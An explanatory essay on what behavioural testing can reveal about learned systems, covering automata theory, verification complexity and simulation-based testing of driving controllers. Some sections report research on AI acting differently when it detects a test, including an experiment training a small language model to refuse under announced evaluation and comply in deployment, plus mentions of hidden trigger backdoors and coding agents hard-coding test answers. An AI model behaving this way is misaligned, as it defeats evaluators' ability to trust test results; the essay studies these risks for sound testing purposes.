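# What behavioural testing can and cannot explain about learned autonomous systems

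## What behavioural probing is and why learned systems make it hard

Behavioural probing means learning about a system by choosing its inputs and observing its outputs or actions. For example, a tester might run a driving system through ten thousand simulated junctions and record where it brakes, or send a language model the same medical question twice, changing only the patient's sex. *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems* (2018) compares this approach to behavioural tests on animals, in which a researcher sets up a standard situation, presents a stimulus and classifies the animal by its response.

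Self-driving cars, clinical prediction models and language-model agents (programs in which a language model acts through tools such as a web browser) are largely learned systems. Their behaviour depends mainly on numbers called weights, which a training process sets, and much less on rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers can both test and read ordinary software, and each check makes up for gaps in the other. Reading a learned system reveals far less, so engineers have to rely more on testing, and it is unclear whether testing can make up for this.

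In research on language models, the word "probe" also names a different tool. The thesis *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) distinguishes behavioural probes from representational ones. In a behavioural probe, a researcher might give a language model the words "The car behind those trees" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "is" or "are" as the next word. An activation probe, which is representational, is a small classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input). The researcher could run many sentences through the model, record the activations and train the classifier to predict from them whether the subject is singular. Alain and Bengio introduced this tool as a "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Unlike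 a behavioural probe, it requires access to the inside of the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that a working classifier shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

### Fixed code and learned weights

Suppose an emergency brake's entire program is one rule: brake if the gap to the car ahead is under 15 metres and the closing speed is over 5 metres per second. An inspector can read both conditions and test all four combinations of true and false, adding cases just above and below each threshold. Engineers who certify safety-critical software do the same on a larger scale. They measure coverage, the share of a program's instructions or branches that the tests have executed. If coverage is low, they can look for the parts of the program that no test has reached.

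A learned controller contains code too, but the code is generic. It multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function, and repeats. According to *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), fewer than 100 lines can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Training doesn't change those lines, only the values that the program keeps in memory. For this reason, *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes treating a network's source code as two separate items, the architecture and the weights. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) concludes that the code holds no information about how the network reaches its decisions.

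Coverage loses most of its value at this point. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, point out that most inputs to a learned component run the same instructions. A handful of tests can therefore reach full coverage and reveal almost nothing about whether the decisions are right. (Ticking off the weights one at a time is no better, since behaviour depends on their combined effect.)

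For example, a braking controller simple enough to work through by hand might take three inputs: the gap to the car ahead in metres, the closing speed in metres per second, and a flag in memory that is 1 if the car detected a wet road earlier in the trip and 0 otherwise. Its code multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products into a score, and brakes if the score is above zero. Suppose that training on two different datasets produces two weight files. File A holds −1, 2 and 8, and file B holds −1, 3 and 0. The car ahead is 20 metres away and the gap is closing at 8 metres per second.

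| Weight file | Memory: dry road (flag 0) | Memory: wet road (flag 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −20 + 16 + 0 = −4, no braking | −20 + 16 + 8 = 4, brakes |
| B | −20 + 24 + 0 = 4, brakes | −20 + 24 + 0 = 4, brakes |

On a dry road, a car running the same code at the same gap and speed brakes with file B loaded but fails to brake with file A. With file A, whether the car brakes at that gap and speed depends on what it detected some time earlier. An inspector who has only the code cannot predict any of the four results.

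An inspector who also has the weight files can predict all four, because there are only three weights and each has a label. Large language models have billions of weights, and no programmer has attached meanings to the quantities inside them. Weights are still readable in principle, though. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, study language models that analyse and repair small networks by working on the weights directly. Labels matter a good deal in such work. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that in one earlier experiment with game-playing networks, the prompt stated what each input channel represented. Similarly, the 8 in file A is informative because the reader already knows that it multiplies the wet-road flag.

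### Weights, context and input

Behaviour can be written as y = f(θ, c, x), where θ is the weights, x is the current input and y is the output or action. The context, c, is everything else that affects the response, including instructions, earlier conversation, memory, sensor history and available tools. The boundary between x and c is partly a matter of convention, since a language model receives its instructions and the user's latest question as one long text. The distinction is still useful because testers tend to vary x deliberately and leave c as they found it.

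In a typical test the tester holds θ fixed by using one version of the system, holds c fixed by starting every trial from the same state, and varies x. The results describe that version in that context. Someone who tests file A only on dry roads can try every combination of gap and speed and never see the effect of the third weight. Language models usually pick each word at random according to computed probabilities, in which case f gives a distribution over outputs and a single trial is one draw from it.

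A tester can fix only an agent's starting context. Each action changes the context for the next one, so after every step the context c becomes c′ = g(c, x, y), where g covers both the system's memory and the world's response. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) accordingly defines behaviour as the regularities in what an agent does as it and its environment interact. It concludes that evaluations should assess the agent in its environment rather than the model alone.

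Two kinds of change can then make the system in use differ from the one tested. First, the system may carry memory forward, so that its context drifts towards states no tester supplied, even though its weights stay the same. This is a serious matter for designs that organise all of an agent's functions around a long-term memory of evolving knowledge, as *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) proposes. A tester who can copy and restore that memory can at least rerun a trial from a given state.

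The other possibility is that the system keeps learning, which changes θ. In the terms of *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), a network that has stopped learning can count as a deterministic component. One that continues to learn may answer the same input differently next month, so old test results describe an earlier snapshot, as Barez and colleagues put it. Delseny and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their analysis to offline learning, which finishes before the system enters service. This restriction is sensible for certifying aircraft, but the problem remains for products whose developers ship new weights every few weeks. Each release has a new θ, so applying old results to it is an inference. *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems* raises the difficulty that correct behaviour may differ between operational settings, so even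 a system that never changes can go from passing to failing.

### Four claims a tester may want to make

A tester may want to know what the system does on the inputs tried, what it will do on other inputs, which feature of an input caused an action, or what internal process or goal produced the action. Each question needs stronger evidence than the one before, and testers can easily treat evidence for one answer as evidence for the next without noticing.

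A claim about only the inputs tried needs little more than an accurate record and, where outputs are random, enough repetitions. Even this involves some interpretation, because someone has to decide what to call the outputs. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses "shutdown avoidance" as a label for outputs that meet a scoring rule under a stated procedure, and makes no claim about intent.

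Predicting behaviour on untested inputs is a much bigger step. A camera that produces colour images of 256 by 256 pixels can deliver 16,777,216 to the power 65,536 different images, a number with more than 473,000 digits. Most of these are meaningless static, but the rest are still far too many to test. IDA, the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, likewise notes that normal testing cannot cover every situation in which an autonomous system in the field might have to make a decision. Any prediction about untested inputs therefore depends on an assumption that connects them to the tested ones, for instance that the tester drew the tests at random from the situations the system will meet. What can be proved from such an assumption is a separate mathematical question.

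An accurate prediction can be based on the wrong cause. Suppose a tester records controller A on ordinary trips, and drivers happen to switch on their headlights whenever the road is wet. The rule "It brakes earlier when the headlights are on" will accurately predict new trips of the same kind, although the headlights don't affect the score. Recording more ordinary trips will not reveal the mistake. The tester needs a counterfactual edit, a single change to the input made to see whether the behaviour changes. In the wet-road case above, where both controllers brake, the tester can edit the memory flag. Setting it to 0 stops the braking with file A but makes no difference with file B, so the wet road was a cause of the braking only with file A. This result applies only to the case tested. At a gap of 10 metres, controller A brakes whatever the flag's value, so a general claim about the flag's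 effect requires edits at many gaps and speeds.

Claims about process or goals go further still. One driving network might estimate stopping distance, while another matches the scene to moments when human drivers braked. The two could respond identically to every change in gap and speed that a tester tries. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, call two systems weakly equivalent when their outputs are the same, and strongly equivalent when they also reach those outputs by matching processes. Behavioural probing most directly provides evidence of weak equivalence.

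Cherep and colleagues state this precisely. Let M be a system's score on a task and φ some property of the system that matters, such as its strategy. If two systems can have the same M but different φ, then M does not identify φ. In their example, two coding agents both make a program pass all its tests, one by hard-coding the answers to the failing cases and the other by repairing the algorithm. They define a behavioural test as a further measurement B, computed from the record of the system's actions, that differs whenever φ differs. For the coding agents, B might be the size or structure of the edit. This works well when the difference in strategy shows in the actions, but the definition does not guarantee that a suitable B exists. If two systems act alike in every possible situation and differ only internally, no function of their actions can distinguish them.

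Behaviour can also fail to reveal a system's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a system whose objective conflicts with its developers' wishes may still act helpfully, because helpful behaviour serves that objective too. Such a system would presumably behave differently from a well-aligned one in some situation, but perhaps only in one that testers cannot stage. Interpretability methods, which explain behaviour by examining a model's internal activity or weights, are meant to answer these questions, though they have difficulties of their own. Barez and colleagues consider them most necessary for detecting intentions that outputs do not reveal and for verifying that a capability is absent, since a behavioural test can only confirm that one is present. Cherep and colleagues see a division of labour in which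 testers find a pattern in behaviour and interpretability researchers then work out how the network produces it.

### Three kinds of access

Which of these claims a tester can support depends partly on permission. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the usual categories:

- Black-box access is permission to query the system and see its outputs, and nothing more.
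- White-box access is permission to read or change the weights and internal activity, which includes training the model further on new examples.
- Outside-the-box access is permission to see training data, design documents, logs and the developer's own test results.

Auditors can also have partial access, known as grey-box access. For example, they might see the probabilities behind each word but not the weights. The categories of access cannot simply be ranked from least to most. An auditor with the full weights may not know what data produced them, and having every design document does not allow an auditor to test a system they cannot query.

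A tester with black-box access to y = f(θ, c, x) chooses x but may not fully control the context c, where the developer may have placed hidden instructions. The developer may also have wrapped the model in filters, and Casper and colleagues note that an auditor with only black-box access cannot study these separately from the rest of the system. A refusal could come from the model or from a filter, and the two would probably fail under different conditions. White-box access exposes θ, while design documents and logs can show the hidden part of c and when θ changed.

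Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should get. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue for black-box access as the minimum in every audit. Their main reason is that an auditor can attribute the resulting evidence to the system itself, whereas a design document describes what somebody meant to build. They also grant that queries cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues object that the auditor's choice of queries biases the findings, and that a developer who knows the queries can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur think access to the entire training process is often unnecessary, and Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access wherever the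 stakes call for closer scrutiny. The case for stopping at black-box access is fairly strong for claims about what a system did when queried, but much weaker for claims about the process or goal behind the answer.

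## What a tester can infer in principle

In 1956 Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, worked out how much an experimenter with only black-box access can learn about a machine. Moore studied finite-state machines, the simplest systems that have a memory. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and the input together determine its next state. The experimenter sees the machine's output at every step but never its state.

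Moore proved that no finite experiment can fully identify such a machine. Some other machine would always have given the same outputs, although a further experiment could tell the two apart. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N inputs, another machine can match the first for N inputs and behave differently afterwards. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) adds that finite observations can therefore put a lower limit on a system's number of states, but never an upper one. For example, an agent that uses a remark from fifty messages ago must have a memory that reaches back that far, but no series of trials can prove that it reaches no further.

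Moore also described a small machine whose starting state can be impossible to recover, even for an experimenter who has the complete table of its rules:

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the machine starts in state 1. The first output, 0, rules out state 4. If the experimenter enters 0, the machine goes to state 4, but it would also have gone there from state 3, so no later output can show which of the two it started in. If the experimenter enters 1 instead, the machine goes to state 3, where it would also have gone from state 2. The experimenter can therefore rule out state 2 or state 3, but not both.

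An experimenter with two copies of the machine in the same starting state can avoid this problem by entering 0 in one and 1 in the other. Testers who can restore an agent's memory can do the same, but only until the agent changes something they cannot reset, such as what a customer thinks after reading its email. Moore's general theorem still applies, because it also covers experiments on several copies.

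### The cost of finding a hidden difference

Moore's theorem leaves open how hard it is to find a difference that exists. Combination locks, which Moore also discussed, show that it can be very hard even when the machines are tiny. Suppose two boxes each have ten keys and a light. Box A's light stays red whatever anyone types. Box B's light is also red, but it turns green when someone types 4, 7, 1, 1, 0, 9 in a row. Box B needs only six states, to track how many digits of the code, from zero to five, the latest keys match.

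There are a million sequences of six keys. A tester who doesn't know the code and tries 10,000 different sequences, resetting the box each time, has a 1% chance of seeing the green light. They would need 500,000 tests for an even chance. A secret trigger phrase in a language model is even harder to find this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 1.6 × 10^28 sequences of six.

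The search takes so long because a nearly correct code looks the same as a completely wrong one. If box B clicked after each correct key, the tester could find the digits one at a time, in at most ten tries each, or 60 in all. Someone who could open the box and watch its counter would have the same advantage.

### Testing with a limit on the number of states

Moore's theorem allows the other machine to be of any size. A tester who can assume that the system has at most a certain number of states is in a much better position, because a finite set of tests can then settle whether it matches a specification. Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a general way to construct such a set, now called the W-method. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, illustrate it with a machine that reads strings of the letters a and b. It should output 1 if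 the second-to-last letter is an a, and 0 otherwise. The specification has four states, one for each combination of the last two letters. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Find a string that leads to each state. The empty string, a, aa and ab will do here.
2. Find a set of strings that tells every pair of states apart. Two are enough here: the empty string, which amounts to looking at the current output, and a.
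3. Join each string from step 1 to each string from step 2, with every possible sequence of up to k + 1 letters in between, where k is the number of extra states that the real system might have.

If the system has no extra states, this gives 14 different strings, none longer than four letters. Any machine with at most four states that gives the right output on those 14 strings gives the right output on every string, however long.

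The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states, k. In this example it is 15 × 2^k − 1, so each extra state roughly doubles it. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives a general upper bound that grows as the number of possible inputs to the power k + 1. The lock fits this pattern. A tester who expects box A has a specification with one state, and box B has five more. With ten possible inputs, that gives 10^(5+1), or one million.

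Vaandrager and Melse doubt that testers can usually justify a small limit, since every additional on/off variable in a program can double its number of states. For the four-state example, a few variables that the specification leaves out have a drastic effect:

| On/off variables missing from the specification | Possible states | Extra states | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 239 |
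| 2 | 16 | 12 | 61,439 |
| 3 | 32 | 28 | 4,026,531,839 |

Every digital system's finite memory limits the number of states it can have, but a single kilobyte already allows 2^8,192.

Vaandrager and Melse propose a more realistic assumption, that every state lies within k inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. This replaces the limit on the number of states and allows machines with far more of them. They prove that several established methods, including the W-method, still find every fault under this assumption. It suits ordinary bugs, which often appear a step or two away from normal operation. It does not reduce the number of tests the lock needs, because the last state before the green light is five key presses from the start.

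The W-method also needs a specification, and a learned system usually has none that covers all of its behaviour. Without one, a tester can try to reconstruct the machine from its responses. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, does this with two kinds of question, which the Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* call membership and equivalence queries. In a membership query, the tester asks how the machine responds to one string. In an equivalence query, the tester proposes a complete model of the machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the answer includes a string on which the model fails.

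L* treats two strings as leading to different states if some continuation produces different outputs after them. When it has enough responses to build a consistent model, it makes an equivalence query to check whether the model matches the system. If it doesn't, the counterexample reveals at least one missing state. "L* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata" (2016) explains that the total work grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of states.

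This efficiency depends on someone who can answer the equivalence queries. Nobody can do that for a real black box, so testers commonly substitute conformance testing, with the learned model as the specification, as Kocsis and colleagues note. This again requires exponentially many tests. For box B, the algorithm would start with a one-state model whose light never turns green. That model fits every response until someone supplies the code, which is the hard part. Combining learning and testing is still useful in practice, and engineers apply the combination, called black-box checking, to control systems.

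### When a system can respond to signs of a test

The difference between the two boxes would hardly ever matter to someone who pressed keys at random. A difference that was common in ordinary use but absent from tests would be more worrying. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses this possibility under the name "normative indistinguishability".

An interaction history is the record of what a system has observed and done so far. A test procedure can produce only a finite set of these histories. An alignment hypothesis specifies how the system would behave in every possible history, for example because it pursues a certain objective or follows certain rules. Each hypothesis implies a policy p(a | h, z), the probability of action a after history h given z, which is any information the system has that correlates with whether a test is under way, such as the format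 of the prompt. The system does not need a concept of testing to respond to z. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a test procedure if they give the same probabilities to everything the evaluator could record.

Santos-Grueiro then assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of histories, that policies can depend on z, and that two hypotheses have policies that agree on all the tested histories but differ on others. Under these assumptions, no test result from that procedure can favour either hypothesis over the other. Good behaviour in the tests is therefore compatible with several accounts of the system's aims.

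Mathematically, the theorem adds little to Moore. Its third assumption is nearly the same as its conclusion, and the proof would still work if the policies ignored z. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as illustrative and conditional, and says that the existence of such hypotheses follows directly from finite testing. The dependence on z still matters because it shows how the untested histories could make up a large part of normal use.

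The same paper illustrates this with a small simulation in which agents had to cross a grid with deadly lava tiles. Every test layout had visible guardrails around a bridge. One agent always tried to avoid the lava. Another took the safe path when it saw enough guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Across 100,000 test episodes each, the agents failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time. In deployment, where guardrails were present only half of the time, the first agent failed in 0.024% of episodes and the second in 48.381%. Even millions more tests with guardrails would not have revealed this difference.

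Santos-Grueiro also built a language model with a switch of this kind, using about 1,500 examples to train the small model Llama-3.2-3B to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. On new prompts with the same announcements, the model chose the intended label every time. Rewording the announcements broke the switch. Of 1,440 prompts with a reworded deployment announcement, 501 produced "refuse", one produced "comply", and 938 produced neither label. The model had apparently learned to respond to particular wording, and a tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed the odd behaviour.

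One objection to the argument is that training favours simple policies, and a policy with a separate mode for tests is needlessly complicated. Santos-Grueiro replies that a small amount of standard training was enough to produce one. This shows that training can produce such a policy, but the training examples in the experiment directly rewarded switching modes, so the result provides little evidence about how often such a policy develops when nobody trains for it. That is an empirical question, as is how often current models recognise tests.

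### Tests that resemble deployment

Suppose a tester picks situations at random from deployment and reproduces them so well that the system observes no difference. The system then cannot detect the test and change its behaviour in response. In the lava simulation, ten such episodes would have a more than 99% chance of exposing the agent that takes the shortcut.

The theorem still holds in this case because any finite sample omits some histories, and two hypotheses can differ on those. But the omitted histories are now mostly rare, so the tester can predict fairly well how the system will usually behave, but still cannot say what it is ultimately aiming at. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) makes a similar comparison between equivalence queries and random sampling. A model that passes enough random checks is probably right about most inputs, whereas an equivalence query would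 confirm that it is right about all of them. The tester can use the statistics of failure rates to work out how many checks are enough.

Random samples from deployment are also informative only to the extent that future use resembles past use. If people press the keys of box B at random, the green light appears about once in a million tries, so tests would probably miss it, but the omission would do little harm. Once somebody publishes the code, the light could appear every day. Similarly, an agent that receives new tools or more authority encounters situations that no earlier sample contained.

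In practice, tests usually differ at least slightly from deployment. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much this can change a system's behaviour. Let I be the mutual information between the system's observations and whether it is in a test or in deployment. This measures how much the observations reveal about which setting the system is in, and is zero if they reveal nothing. The setting can affect the system's action only through its observations, so the action cannot reveal more about the setting than the observations do. It follows that, if the two settings are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I).

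For example, a cue that appears in every test and in half of all deployment cases gives I ≈ 0.216, measured with natural logarithms. The limit is then about 66 percentage points, and the 48-point gap in the lava simulation falls within it. To guarantee a gap of less than one percentage point, I must be below 0.00005, which is possible only if any cues are very faint. Testers cannot measure I directly, but they can train a classifier to separate records of tests from records of deployment. If the classifier succeeds, there is a leak, but its failure does not rule one out, because the system might notice something that the classifier missed.

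Smooth behaviour would also help by making one test informative about many nearby inputs. In the braking example, controller A had a score of −4 at a gap of 20 metres on a dry road, and it brakes only if the score is above zero. If the tester can see the score and knows that it changes by at most 1 per metre, this one test proves that the car will not brake at any gap between 16 and 24 metres at the same speed. The result does not extend to a wet road, because the wet-road flag jumps from 0 to 1 with no values in between.

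If similar inputs produce similar responses, a tester can infer how a system behaves between tested points, but the number of tests needed still grows quickly with the number of input quantities. If ten evenly spaced values are enough for each quantity, two quantities need 100 tests and six need a million. A camera image has tens of thousands of pixels, far too many to test this way. The tester also needs a reason to believe that the response is smooth, because finite testing from outside cannot rule out a jump between two tested points. For some inputs, smoothness is undesirable. Adding the word "not" to an instruction changes the text only slightly but should change the behaviour completely.

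### What access to the weights adds

Moore's theorem does not apply to an inspector who can read a network's code and final weights, because nothing about the machine is hidden from them. It still applies to someone who only records activations during tests. For example, a tester cannot infer controller A's wet-road weight from scores recorded on dry roads. Santos-Grueiro recommends adding internal states to test records, which can distinguish two systems that act alike but compute differently on the tested inputs. Those records would still miss a switch that leaves no trace in any tested case.

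For an inspector who has the weights, the remaining obstacle is the amount of calculation. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A typical verification problem is to determine whether any input in a given region leads to an unacceptable output. If the inspector fixes which units are on and which are off, the rest of the network is linear and the problem is easy. There are at most 1,024 combinations to check with 10 units, but there could be about 2 × 10^90 with 300.

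Guy Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on the verification program Reluplex that this problem is NP-complete. A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Here, the inspector can check a proposed unacceptable case by running the network on it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it in general would also give fast methods for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

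The proof works by building logic puzzles into networks. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause holds, where a clause might be "x or y or z". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. A network can add up these results for all the clauses, with extra units to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Its output can then reach the total number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

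Proving a network safe means showing that no unacceptable case exists, which is correspondingly hard (coNP-hard). *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this result from deep networks to those with a single hidden layer and one output. These results concern the worst case, and actual networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues themselves verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units. However, according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), exact verification stays hard when random noise disturbs the weights, so the hard cases do not arise only from finely tuned weights.

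In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, found by an AI model, that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. Network verification is still NP-complete, because the proof of that doesn't rely on the hypothesis. A method can also be subexponential without running in polynomial time. For example, one that takes 2^√n steps would need about 10^30 steps for 10,000 variables.

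Some more precise results did depend on the hypothesis. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network can ever produce a positive output. For an input description of length N and a network with ℓ layers and d inputs, a known algorithm takes roughly N^((ℓ−1)d) steps. Assuming the hypothesis, the paper proved that no algorithm could have an exponent that grows more slowly than (ℓ + d)². With the hypothesis refuted, the proof no longer establishes this bound, so a substantially faster algorithm may exist, but the refutation does not supply one or make verification faster in practice. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* uses OpenAI's own parameters to show that its algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any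 computer could store.

Even a fast verifier would need a precise statement of what to verify. "The controller brakes whenever the gap is under 10 metres and the closing speed is over 5 metres per second" defines a region of inputs and an acceptable output. Nobody knows how to write "the agent is honest" in this form, so the verifier has no exact problem to solve for many questions about aims. The difficulty is greater when a developer has deliberately hidden something. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who controls training can plant responses to secret inputs that no efficient test will reveal, and that in some kinds of network even full access to the weights does not help.

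## Searching simulations for failures in driving and control systems

Testers can search for a controller's failures even when nobody can prove it safe, and in a simulator they can do so without crashing real cars. They must decide what counts as a failure when nobody has specified the right action for every scene. They must also choose which scenes to run, because there are far more than they can test. Metamorphic testing helps mainly with judging the controller's actions, falsification with directing the search, and black-box checking with reusing what testers learned from earlier runs.

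### Metamorphic testing

Nobody can say exactly how many degrees a car should steer in a given photograph of a road. It is easier to say how the angle should respond to a change in the scene. A tester can use this as follows:

1. Run the system on an original scene and record its action.
2. Change the scene in a way that should leave the right action the same, for instance by adding light rain or shifting the image slightly.
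3. Run the system on the changed scene.
4. Flag the pair if the two actions differ by more than a set tolerance.

Suppose a network steers 3 degrees left on a clear road and 9 degrees left once the tester adds rain. At least one of these angles is wrong by 3 degrees or more, and the tester has shown this without knowing the right angle.

Testers call the expected link between a system's actions before and after a change to its input a metamorphic relation. The relation can require the action to stay the same or to change in a certain direction. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses both kinds: a car avoiding an obstacle should keep its steering unchanged when the tester adds other vehicles, and a car should slow down when day turns to night. Testers can also combine changes, which gives a very large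 number of possible tests. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) therefore uses an optimisation algorithm to look for combinations of image changes that expose failures.

*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole procedure. Language models turned 110 traffic rules from Germany and California into relations such as "if a red light appears at an intersection, the car should slow down". Other models matched these relations to 384 short clips of real driving, edited the images and generated new video from them. Six driving networks then predicted speed and steering for the original and edited clips. Their predictions broke the relation for between 9% and 28% of the edited clips, depending on the network and the country. With nine relations written by experts, the range was 5% to 16%.

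These percentages are not failure rates, because both the edits and the relations were often faulty. Fewer than half of the edited clips passed the automatic validity checks, mainly because the image editor had not made the requested change. Fifteen licensed drivers then judged a sample of 118 valid pairs. They saw nothing wrong in about a third of the cases the method had flagged and objected to about a third of those it had passed. In one flagged case, a network kept its speed when snow appeared, which the drivers considered safe enough. In another case, the network slowed for a red light but didn't stop, and it passed because the relation required only slowing down.

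The networks in this experiment also only made predictions about clips and never drove, so a steering error could not put the car in a worse position for the next frame. Testing whether an error grows into a crash requires a simulator that responds to the car's actions.

### Robustness-guided falsification

Falsification starts from a written requirement and searches for inputs that break it. A plain pass or fail gives the search little to go on, so the tester replaces it with a number called the robustness, or margin. For the requirement "always keep at least two metres from the car ahead", the margin of a run is

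ρ = the minimum over time of (gap − 2).

If ρ is negative, the car has broken the requirement. For more complicated requirements, ρ is the smaller of the two margins for "A and B", the larger for "A or B", and the margin of A with its sign reversed for "not A".

For example, suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, 25 metres apart, and the one in front brakes to a stop. The tested car reacts after one second and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It travels 20 metres before braking and 40 metres while braking, or 60 in all. The tester can vary how hard the front car brakes:

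| Front car's braking (m/s²) | Its stopping distance (m) | Smallest gap (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 25 + 50 − 60 = 15 | 13 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 + 40 − 60 = 5 | 3 |
| 5.5 | 36.4 | 25 + 36.4 − 60 = 1.4 | −0.6 |

The first two runs pass, but the margin falls from 13 to 3, so harder braking is worth trying next. The third run breaks the requirement. A real search may vary dozens of quantities, and an optimisation algorithm chooses the next run. The algorithm might make small changes to the run closest to failure so far, or combine the settings of two runs that came close. Testers can also concentrate on dangerous moments. The tool in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) goes back to just before the riskiest part of a simulated drive and gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle.

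Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, measured how well such searches work on a standard simulation of an automatic transmission, which has no learned parts. The inputs were throttle and brake, and the falsification tool Breach had 15 minutes for each requirement. One set of nine requirements had the speed stay below limits ranging from 100 to 120. Breach found violations of all nine in each of ten repetitions, while random sampling found violations of 5.7 on average.

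Breach did much worse on five requirements that set a minimum speed for third gear. It broke exactly two of them in each repetition, while another method broke 4.9 on average. The problem was the margin that guides Breach's search. A rule about third gear holds automatically when the transmission is in any other gear, so small changes to the throttle may not change the margin at all, which leaves the search without guidance.

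### Black-box checking

Falsification usually discards what it has learned about the system when it moves on to another requirement. Black-box checking keeps this information in a state machine, which it builds with query learning of the kind described in the previous section. Suppose the requirement is that a server must never open a session before the user logs in. The method then repeats this loop:

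1. Send sequences of inputs to the server and build a state machine that reproduces its responses.
2. Use a model checker, a program that examines every path through a state machine, to look for one that opens a session without a login.
3. If there is such a path, run its inputs on the real server. If the server opens the session, the tester has found a bug. If it doesn't, the model is wrong, and the result helps to correct it.
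4. If there is no such path, run further tests to find a difference between the model and the server. Any difference leads to a better model. If the tests find none, the method stops and reports that it found no violation.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested black-box checking on 77 systems, including Bluetooth devices, software for secure connections and industrial controllers. For convenience, they used state machines that earlier researchers had extracted from the real products, which also let them check how many violations existed. Where the method could learn the complete model, checking every intermediate version exposed violations with 3.4% of the queries needed to learn the whole model before checking it.

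Complete models were often unnecessary. One controller had 3,966 states, but models with an average of 29 states revealed all five of its violations within a budget of about 100,000 input steps. Across the 30 industrial controllers, with budgets of up to 100 million steps, the method found 94% of the violations. The missed violations were unevenly spread, and in one controller the method found only three out of eight.

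Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with tests generated directly from the requirements. Black-box checking found 27 violations in all 50 repetitions. The other method never found eight of them, even though it could run ten tests for every query black-box checking had needed.

The third step of the loop is essential because the learned models can be quite inaccurate. Waga took ten models of the transmission, learned while testing one set of requirements, and checked them against four other requirements. The checks produced 34 supposed violations, but only five occurred when Waga ran the inputs on the transmission simulation. Most of the others came close to a violation, so the models were still useful as a rough guide.

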